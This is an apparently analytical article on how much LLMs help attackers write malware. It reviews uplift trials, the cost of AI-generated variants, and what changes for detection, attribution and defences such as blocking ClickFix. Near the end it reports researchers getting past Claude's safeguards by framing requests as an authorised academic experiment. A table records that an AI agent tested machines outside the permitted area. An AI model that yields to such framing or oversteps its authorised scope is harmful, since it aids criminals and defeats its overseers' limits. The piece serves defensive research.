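The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned a randomised trial from the research organisation RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which gave half of 157 participants access to leading models of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of challenges that together make up a complete attack.

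Most of the differences were too small or uncertain to rule out chance. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

The trial also produced what may be the closest published figures to X-Force's claim. Among people who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but neither result was statistically significant. The comparison excludes everyone who failed. If AI helped some slow people finish, they would have lowered the AI group's average speed, so the true gain could be larger. Refusals also slowed people down. Half of the people with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40 percent of that half needed three or more follow-ups.

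At 1.4 times the speed, a five-day job takes about three and a half days, which is "a fraction" only in the literal sense.

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, came closer to malware writing by testing whether code from mid-2025 models helped novices with eight small attack tasks. In 101 attempts by 38 people, those with AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet. The 95 percent confidence interval was 0.16 to 1.71 steps, so the gain could be trivial or quite large. A second analysis compared results task by task and estimated a 59 percent chance that a random assisted attempt beat a random unassisted one. Its interval, 46 to 72 percent, includes 50 percent, which would mean no effect.

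The largest gains come from a more recent trial. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired 40 people by their experience in penetration testing, then randomly gave one person in each pair an AI coding agent running a DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours to find weaknesses in the same test network, and more serious findings earned more points.

| | With AI | Without AI | The AI agent alone |
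|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Best score | 135 | 158 | 76 |
| Got findings on internal machines | 13 of 20 people | 3 of 20 people | No |
| Tested machines outside the permitted area | 15 of 20 people | 2 of 20 people | Yes |

The average score with AI was about 2.5 times as high, but this doesn't mean that AI made people 2.5 times as fast, because some of those who never reached the internal machines might not have done so in a month. The best tester worked without AI, so the tool did not replace the skill of the strongest testers. Criminals don't need permission to test a machine, but they give defenders more chances to notice them when they probe the wrong ones.

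### Do beginners gain most?

In both the RAND trial and *Script Kiddie Uplift*, weaker participants seemed to gain more from AI. Che and colleagues found that people below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47 percent of their gap to the top performers. Some of that gain may be chance, since people who do badly once tend to do better the next time anyway.

IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports contrasting results from a three-day hacking contest in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 didn't. Experienced teams gained from AI, but less-skilled teams did worse with it. In *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, the organiser, Hack The Box, presents the results as advice for companies building security teams. Teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

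*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason for the difference. The researchers watched 41 people use an AI assistant in a 24-hour contest and found that poor instructions and missing context often held them back more than the model's reasoning did. The study had no group without AI, so it can't show how much the assistant helped. The researchers also ran AI agents on the same challenges without human direction. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, and cost $96.32 to run. The agents needed about a fifth of the human teams' running time.

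AI may also help beginners with one task and hinder them with another. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), a study of people working out what unfamiliar programs do, reports that AI brought novices to an expert's level of understanding. It also reports that AI was least useful for finding vulnerabilities, because false alarms hurt trust and performance.

If bad instructions are the main obstacle, agents that need fewer instructions should help beginners more than chatbots do. RAND's follow-up, published four weeks after the first trial's weak results, supports this. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the original trial's challenges to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in all, with simple requests that contained no meaningful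 security knowledge.

The follow-up tested agents, not beginners using agents, and nobody was defending the target systems. One model also saved time by using progress that another had left on a target. Even so, the first trial is now a poor guide to what a beginner with a current agent could do.

### Does the code work?

An LLM saves less time if its user has to repair the code. In November 2025, Netskope's *The Future of Malware is LLM-powered* reported tests of scripts meant to detect whether they were running on a virtual machine. On an Amazon cloud desktop, GPT-4's scripts worked in 3 of 20 runs. In a preliminary test, GPT-5's worked in 18 of 20. GPT-4's had also worked in 18 of 20 runs on an ordinary computer, but a script that always returned "no" would have passed every run there.

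In *ORCAGen*, Ahmed, Sajid and colleagues (2026) had models write small Windows programs that imitated malware, to test defences against them. Code from GPT-5.5 and the much older GPT-4o worked first time in 14 of 15 cases. Code from Qwen3-Coder, an open model small enough to run on a good home computer, worked first time in 12, and code from Gemini 3.5 Flash in 11. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write any.

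These rates probably overstate the models' ability. The researchers supplied a lot of technical material, and the programs only had to work on an isolated Windows 7 machine. They did not have to evade security software or stay in contact with an attacker's server for a week, as Slopoly did. Two models from different generations also scored the same, which suggests that the tasks were too easy to show a difference between them.

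### What ordinary programmers gain

Researchers have much more data on ordinary software, but the results vary widely. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites trials in which AI made programmers 21 to 56 percent faster on isolated tasks, and another in which it made experienced open-source developers 19 percent slower.

One study followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the pull requests (proposed code changes) that each engineer completed. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use, but the company neared its goal only in the tenth month. When the analysis controlled more strictly for factors that affected all the developers, the estimated gain from AI was about 50 percent. The share of code changes that developers later reversed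 stayed flat, while each reviewer had about twice as many to check.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied how AI tools affected both coding and finished releases among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code. Using all the types of AI tool they examined raised coding activity by 180 percent, but the number of projects by 50 percent and finished releases by only 30 percent. In four large app stores, new apps attracted no more total use than before. Demirer told MIT Sloan that developers report doing in minutes "what used to take an entire day". Such reports, which are much like X-Force's claim, can be true even when finished releases grow far less than coding activity.

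Demirer and colleagues think human work on the later steps delays the rest. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so extra code is a poor substitute for a person's time. For example, if code and human effort count equally at one stage of production, the output is ((c⁻³ + h⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3), where c is the amount of code, h is the human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling the code alone raises output by 21 percent. Ten times the code raises it by 26 percent, and unlimited code adds almost nothing more.

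This pattern probably carries over to ransomware, because someone still has to get into the network, explore it and negotiate with the victim. The 30 percent figure doesn't carry over, because a criminal can use a script without a colleague's approval or customers to download it, and so could keep more of the time saved on coding. A small new backdoor also suits AI well, since He and colleagues found the largest gains in newer code and hardly any in old code.

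Other differences reduce the gain for criminals. The company in that study paid for commercial AI tools without usage limits, and its developers had months to learn them. Criminals may face refusals, banned accounts or weaker models. Their code also has to get past security products, so they must spend part of their time testing it against defences that keep changing.

### A worked example

Suppose a ransomware crew spends 40 days on an operation, including 5 days writing a backdoor. If an LLM makes the writing ten times as fast, the backdoor takes half a day. The crew saves 4.5 days, or about 11 percent of the operation. Even if writing the backdoor took no time, the crew would save only 12.5 percent.

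The table shows variations of this example. All the day counts are invented, but the speed-ups of 1.4 and 2.2 come from the RAND trial, where they applied to hacking challenges.

| What AI speeds up | Days without AI | Days with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One backdoor, 1.4 times as fast | 40 | 38.6 | 4% |
| One backdoor, 2.2 times as fast | 40 | 37.3 | 7% |
| One backdoor, 10 times as fast | 40 | 35.5 | 11% |
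| Four backdoors, each 10 times as fast | 55 | 37 | 33% |
| One backdoor, 10 times as fast, and everything else twice as fast | 40 | 18 | 55% |

The calculation assumes the crew does one thing at a time. If one member writes the backdoor while the others are breaking in, writing it faster may not end the operation sooner. Slopoly probably saved no time in the attack X-Force investigated, because the attackers already had two working backdoors on the network.

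AI saves more time if defenders keep recognising the crew's tools, because the crew then has to replace them. If it has to write four backdoors instead of one, the same tenfold speed-up saves a third of the operation's time. But five days is a realistic estimate for writing each replacement without AI only if the crew needs new code. Builders and crypters could already make an old tool look different in much less time.

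A percentage of time saved means little for a newcomer who couldn't write a backdoor without AI, because what matters is whether AI makes an attack possible at all. But a newcomer could already download a public tool such as FRUITSHELL, and someone with a backdoor still needs to know how to take over a company's network. AI would make a bigger difference if it also did some of the other 35 days' work. Agents are beginning to do this, as in the 3AM operation that Baciu described.

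### Scripts and complex malware

How much time AI saves also depends on what the criminal wants to build. Anna Pham of Huntress thought AI could already write scripts effectively, but she told IT Brew in March 2026 that complex Go or Rust malware still needed "a lot of tuning".

A later Huntress case fits that observation. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes a June break-in where the attacker used an AI-written PowerShell script to list a Windows network's users and computers. The script was titled "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED", which suggests earlier versions had failed and the attacker spent some time getting it to work. But one more script is weak support, because AI-written code is much harder to recognise in compiled programs.

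VoidLink, a large compiled framework, is the best counterexample that predates Pham's remark, although its developer's detailed plans and repeated testing arguably count as a lot of tuning. The limit Pham described was therefore already more about the criminal's effort than about what was possible.

The programming language no longer seems to be much of an obstacle. The company He and colleagues studied writes some of its newer services in Go, and by April 2026 it labelled about 90 percent of all its pull requests as AI-authored. Its developers could use the best tools openly and review the results, but a criminal who can program could work in much the same way.

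Models have also become much better at hacking tasks. According to AISI, no model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeds 73 percent of the time. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by Lyptus Research, which tested ten professionals for comparison. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half of the time on tasks that take an expert about three hours. The length of tasks that models could handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. In February 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have since exceeded that trend. These tests mostly involve finding and exploiting weaknesses, so they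 are only indirect evidence about writing malware.

Pham's observation is probably out of date for the best models, but it may still describe many criminals' experience if, as IBM expects, most of them use free or self-hosted models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports a British and American government test of one such alternative, the open model Kimi K3, on a simulated company network that would take an expert about 20 hours to get through. Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. But the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which a criminal using the ordinary services would still have to get past.

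## What cheap, disposable malware would change for defenders

IBM ends its report on Slopoly with a forecast about "ephemeral malware", which an attacker can use once and then have rewritten. If an LLM can write a new backdoor for almost nothing, attackers can use a different one on each victim, and a file signature from one attack will miss the next. Analysts will also find it harder to trace similar backdoors to one developer, because many people could have made them with little effort.

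X-Force expects AI to lead to more malware, but not yet to much better malware. There is good evidence that new variants take little effort to make, but less evidence that they will evade detection or hide who is attacking.

### What a new variant costs

In *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of having Claude Opus 4.6 write 200 versions of a program that finds files, encrypts them and sends them to a server. The system tested each version and returned any errors to the model to fix. A working version cost $0.41 on average when the model had only a description of the task, and $0.73 when it also had a history of earlier versions and instructions to write something different. Interlock claimed about 80 victims in 2025, so a new program for each of them would have cost about $58 in total at the higher price.

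These prices exclude the attacker's own time. Someone has to build such a system and test its output against security products. A backdoor also has to work with its server, so if an attacker replaces only the client, the new one must still send messages that the old server can process. Defenders can learn to recognise those messages, and the attacker can't change them without changing the server too.

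*APT36*, by Schipor, Vrabie and colleagues, describes what is probably the best public example of disposable malware in real attacks. APT36, a Pakistan-based espionage group that mainly targets the Indian government, was producing new variants every day. Its project files contained traces of AI coding tools. The malware was often poorly made. One program for stealing browser passwords still had a placeholder where its server's address belonged, so it could not send the stolen passwords anywhere.

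APT36 and Hive0163 both used disposable malware alongside their usual tools. APT36 kept established tools such as Cobalt Strike, a commercial hacking framework, as a backup. Hive0163 already had two proven backdoors on the network when it installed Slopoly.

### Which signatures go stale

Any change to a file, however small, changes its fingerprint. Builders and crypters were making such changes long before LLMs, so defenders who relied on exact fingerprints already had trouble recognizing altered files. Amazon found that Interlock altered most of its tools for each target.

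An LLM can also rewrite the program itself, while older methods mostly repackage the same code, according to Gen Digital's *Promptmorphism* (2026). Rewriting makes it harder for software to sort related files into families. When Hortea and colleagues asked an LLM for varied code, their sorting software could not place 88 to 93 percent of the samples for three of the program's four parts.

Simple signatures still worked. Hortea and colleagues needed at most three short pieces of text to match all 100 versions of each part. The model never changed the file names, function names and other code that connected the parts, and the signatures matched those.

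This result may not hold for real attackers. Hortea and colleagues specified how the parts should connect, so the model had little freedom to change those names. They acknowledge that an attacker could ask for the whole program in one piece. They could also see all 100 versions when they picked the signatures, whereas a defender with one copy would have to guess which lines would appear in the next.

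Fast-changing malware isn't proof of AI use either. Gen Digital tracked a loader that several criminal campaigns shared. Within days, its makers moved the hidden malware to different parts of the file, split it into pieces and changed the encryption. The company presents this as an example of the trend, but notes that templates, automated build systems or manual work can produce the same effect.

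### What behaviour still gives away

Behaviour-based detection is based on what a program does, so a rewritten file that does the same things should still trigger it. Unit 42 found existing behavioural methods sufficient for the AI-linked malware it studied. Hortea and colleagues did not test whether their variants could evade behaviour-based detection.

According to SC Media, traditional antivirus signatures are ineffective against a one-off script like the AI-written one Huntress found in June. But the attacker in that case had logged in through Remote Desktop with stolen credentials, put tools in a common Windows folder, and taken data out with legitimate cloud tools. A defender could have noticed any of these steps without recognising the script.

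Behaviour-based detection has weaknesses too. Schipor and colleagues point out that many detection rules are designed for malware written in common languages such as C++ and C#. APT36 used Nim, Zig and Crystal, which few programmers know but an LLM can write. It also sent commands through services such as Slack, Discord and Google Sheets, whose traffic looks normal in many offices.

Scripts like Slopoly may become harder to find. In IT Brew's *AI-generated malware off to a sloppy start for ransomware actors, IBM says* (2026), Agnes Ramos-Beauchamp of X-Force predicts that they will be better disguised, have settings that change and evade detection more effectively.

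### Who is behind a new file

Previously unseen malware does not always prevent defenders from attributing an attack. X-Force had never seen Slopoly before and reported no code in common with Hive0163's other tools. It could still attribute the attack to the group because the same intrusion included NodeSnake, InterlockRAT and the Interlock ransomware.

Investigators also use evidence from outside the malware files. In December 2025, attackers were distributing malware disguised as Microsoft Teams installers. IBM X-Force linked this campaign to Hive0163 with high confidence because it had seen the attackers manually visit the download site during an Interlock attack. That evidence would still have existed if the attackers had rewritten the installer.

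Schipor and colleagues attributed the daily variants to APT36 with medium confidence, based mainly on the group's familiar tools, including a loader from earlier campaigns. The targets also fitted the group. A group can therefore produce disposable malware and still be recognisable, but APT36 was recognisable partly because it kept using its old tools. The attribution would have been weaker if it had replaced those as well.

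The argument holds best when an analyst has only a file, such as when someone uploads malware to VirusTotal without saying where it came from, or when a company removes a backdoor before the attackers do anything else. This is also common in research on how criminal groups are related. For example, X-Force built most of its map of the malware around Interlock and Rhysida from infections where it saw only one stage.

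Much of the evidence connecting those two groups is shared code, such as the similarities between Supper and InterlockRAT. If both groups had used newly generated backdoors in every attack, X-Force might never have found the connection. Signing certificates, which make a program look trustworthy to Windows, can sometimes provide other evidence of a link. X-Force found the same certificate on a JunkFiction downloader and a copy of Supper. But criminals buy these certificates from specialist sellers, so two files with the same certificate may have only a supplier in common.

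LLMs could also make unrelated attackers look connected. Programmers have habits that can identify their code. In *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025), a study of code style, an LLM picked the right author from more than 500 C++ programmers 65 percent of the time, with one sample from each for comparison. But code from an LLM would mostly contain the model's habits. Two criminals who had never met could get similar scripts from the same chatbot, so an analyst shouldn't treat thorough comments and similar function names as evidence of a shared developer.

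X-Force also warns that malware will become a worse guide to attackers' abilities. This seems right, since malware can already make attackers look less or more skilled than they are. Someone who had seen only Slopoly might have taken Hive0163 for beginners, while Check Point at first took VoidLink for the work of an advanced group.

### What could have interrupted this attack

IBM advises defenders to protect against ClickFix by disabling the Windows Run box or monitoring its history, to favour behaviour-based detection over signatures, and to search their networks for the servers and files listed in its report. The table matches these measures, and one from Microsoft, to the stages of the Slopoly attack.

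| Measure | Stage | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the Run box | Initial access | Stops the user from pasting the command there |
| Restrict PowerShell for ordinary users | Initial access | Stops the command wherever the user pastes it |
| Monitor the Run box history | Just after initial access | Alerts staff while the attackers have only one machine |
| Behaviour-based detection | Backdoors and persistence | Flags the new scheduled task and the regular beacons |
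| Behaviour-based detection | Theft and encryption | Flags large uploads or a program that rewrites many files |
| Search for the listed servers and files | Later attacks | Finds other victims of the same servers |

The measures against ClickFix would have helped most, because they could have stopped the attack before it installed any backdoor. Blocking Slopoly alone would have left NodeSnake and InterlockRAT in place. Measures against ClickFix also work the same way whether a person or an LLM wrote the malware that follows.

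#### Ways around the Run box

Attackers can avoid the Run box, as some who spread Interlock's malware had already done. The DFIR Report's *KongTuke FileFix Leads to New Interlock RAT Variant* describes hacked websites switching to FileFix in mid-2025. SecurityWeek explains that a button on the page opens File Explorer and copies PowerShell code to the clipboard. The page then tells the user to paste what it claims is a file path into File Explorer's address bar, which runs the code.

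Other attackers direct the user to Windows Terminal, a program for typing commands. SecurityWeek's *ClickFix Attack Uses Windows Terminal to Evade Detection* describes a version that opens it with a keyboard shortcut. Microsoft's *TerminalFix campaign deploys reverse tunnel through multistage intrusion* (2026) describes another, and recommends restricting PowerShell for ordinary users and considering blocking the Run box. Doing both covers more versions of the trick, but might not have stopped Slopoly, which ran on a server where the attackers may have had an administrator's account.

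Monitoring has the same gap. Windows keeps a list of Run box commands in a registry key called RunMRU. According to Mishcon de Reya's *From clipboard to compromise*, responders can use it to confirm that someone ran a ClickFix command. Commands that a user pastes into Terminal or File Explorer don't go through the Run box, so they wouldn't appear in this list.

#### Catching the later stages

The DFIR Report's case shows what behaviour-based detection could look for. Interlock's operators had replaced their JavaScript backdoor with one in PHP, a language used mostly for websites. PowerShell started the PHP program from a folder in the user's profile, and the program immediately listed the computer's services, drives and network neighbours. This sequence would be unusual on an ordinary office computer, so a rule that flags it could have caught the new backdoor, which a signature for the JavaScript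 file would have missed.

The later stages are harder to judge because the attackers used legitimate tools. An administrator may also scan the network or copy a lot of data to Azure with AzCopy, so rules that flag every such case will produce many false alarms that somebody has to check. Microsoft lists alerts for most stages of the TerminalFix attack, from the pasted command to the hidden tunnel, but gives no false-alarm rates. X-Force did not say what security software the Slopoly victim used or whether it raised any alerts.

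Searching for the evidence X-Force listed would have been the least useful measure against disposable malware. The list has a few dozen server addresses and one file fingerprint, which comes from the redacted copy of Slopoly that X-Force uploaded to VirusTotal and so would not match the original script. Slopoly's domain was already inactive, and most of the other addresses are Cloudflare tunnels, which attackers can easily replace. The list can still help defenders look for earlier attacks in old network records.

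### What AI companies can do

X-Force thinks the effect of AI on cybercrime will depend mainly on which models criminals can get. It expects some government hackers to have private models, and well-funded criminals to use paid services or stolen access keys. It expects most others to use free, anonymous services or run models on their own computers. X-Force doesn't give evidence for these proportions.

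A company that runs its own model can refuse requests for malware, but these can be hard to recognize because malware often does the same things as ordinary software. A backup program also finds files, encrypts them and sends them to a server. Unit 42 says of LLMs in general that their ability to write and fix code quickly is useful to both attackers and defenders.

Hortea and colleagues got around Claude's safeguards by telling the model it was an academic assistant in an authorised experiment and ordering it to output only code. They were academics, but a criminal could use the same prompt. Anthropic has since started a programme that turns off some safeguards for approved security researchers. This could let the company refuse more requests from everyone else without blocking legitimate work, if it can reliably check who the researchers are.

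Companies can also ban accounts, as Anthropic did with the ransomware seller it caught. A ban is only a small setback for a criminal who can open another account or use a service that doesn't require one. If the criminal is using a stolen key, blocking it also cuts off the key's real owner.

Misuse reports from AI companies can help defenders who never see the attackers' conversations with the AI. They are most useful when they include details that other companies can search for, such as server addresses or file fingerprints. Anthropic's report on the ransomware seller did not include file fingerprints.

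CIO Dive presented the Slopoly report as an example of how AI companies are still failing to stop their models from helping criminals. It also reported that the attackers had got around the model's restrictions, but left out X-Force's caveat that the model may have had none. If the attackers ran the model themselves, no AI company could have seen the request or refused it.

### When the weights are public

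A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them and a suitable computer can run the model. Once a company publishes the weights, it can't read users' prompts, ban users or recall the copies. Before release, it can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users can retrain it to comply.

Public models can already help create malware variants. *LLMalMorph* (2025) used an open model without extra training to make 618 variants of ten malicious programs. More than 72 percent had lower detection rates than the originals, mostly against scanners that rely on signatures. For the four programs the researchers checked, at least 66 percent of the variants that better evaded detection still worked.

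Very small models remain unreliable. Hortea and colleagues tested seven models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on the simplest part of their task. The largest produced working code in 5.1 percent of 2,480 attempts, and five of the models never succeeded. But criminals can use larger ones, and the earlier PowerShell study got convincing malware from models that can run on consumer hardware.

X-Force warns that an "uncontrolled release" of AI without enough safeguards could open a "Pandora's box". People who favour tighter controls on release argue that companies should test models for dangerous abilities before publishing them, because publication can't be undone. Hortea and colleagues warn that if defenders use a public model to recognise malware, attackers can run the same model privately and keep changing their code until the model no longer flags it.

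People who favour open release argue that defenders need these models too. A hospital can use one to examine a suspicious file without sending patient data to an outside company, and researchers can repeat each other's experiments without a provider's permission. They also argue that withholding a model achieves little if a competitor publishes a similar one.

The disagreement depends largely on what a new model would let criminals do that they can't already do. Tighter limits on releasing models would come too late for scripts as simple as Slopoly, because models that can write them are already public. Limits could matter more for agents that carry out whole break-ins. In the British and American government test, the open model Kimi K3 made much less progress than the leading American models, so criminals who can use only open models may still lack important capabilities.
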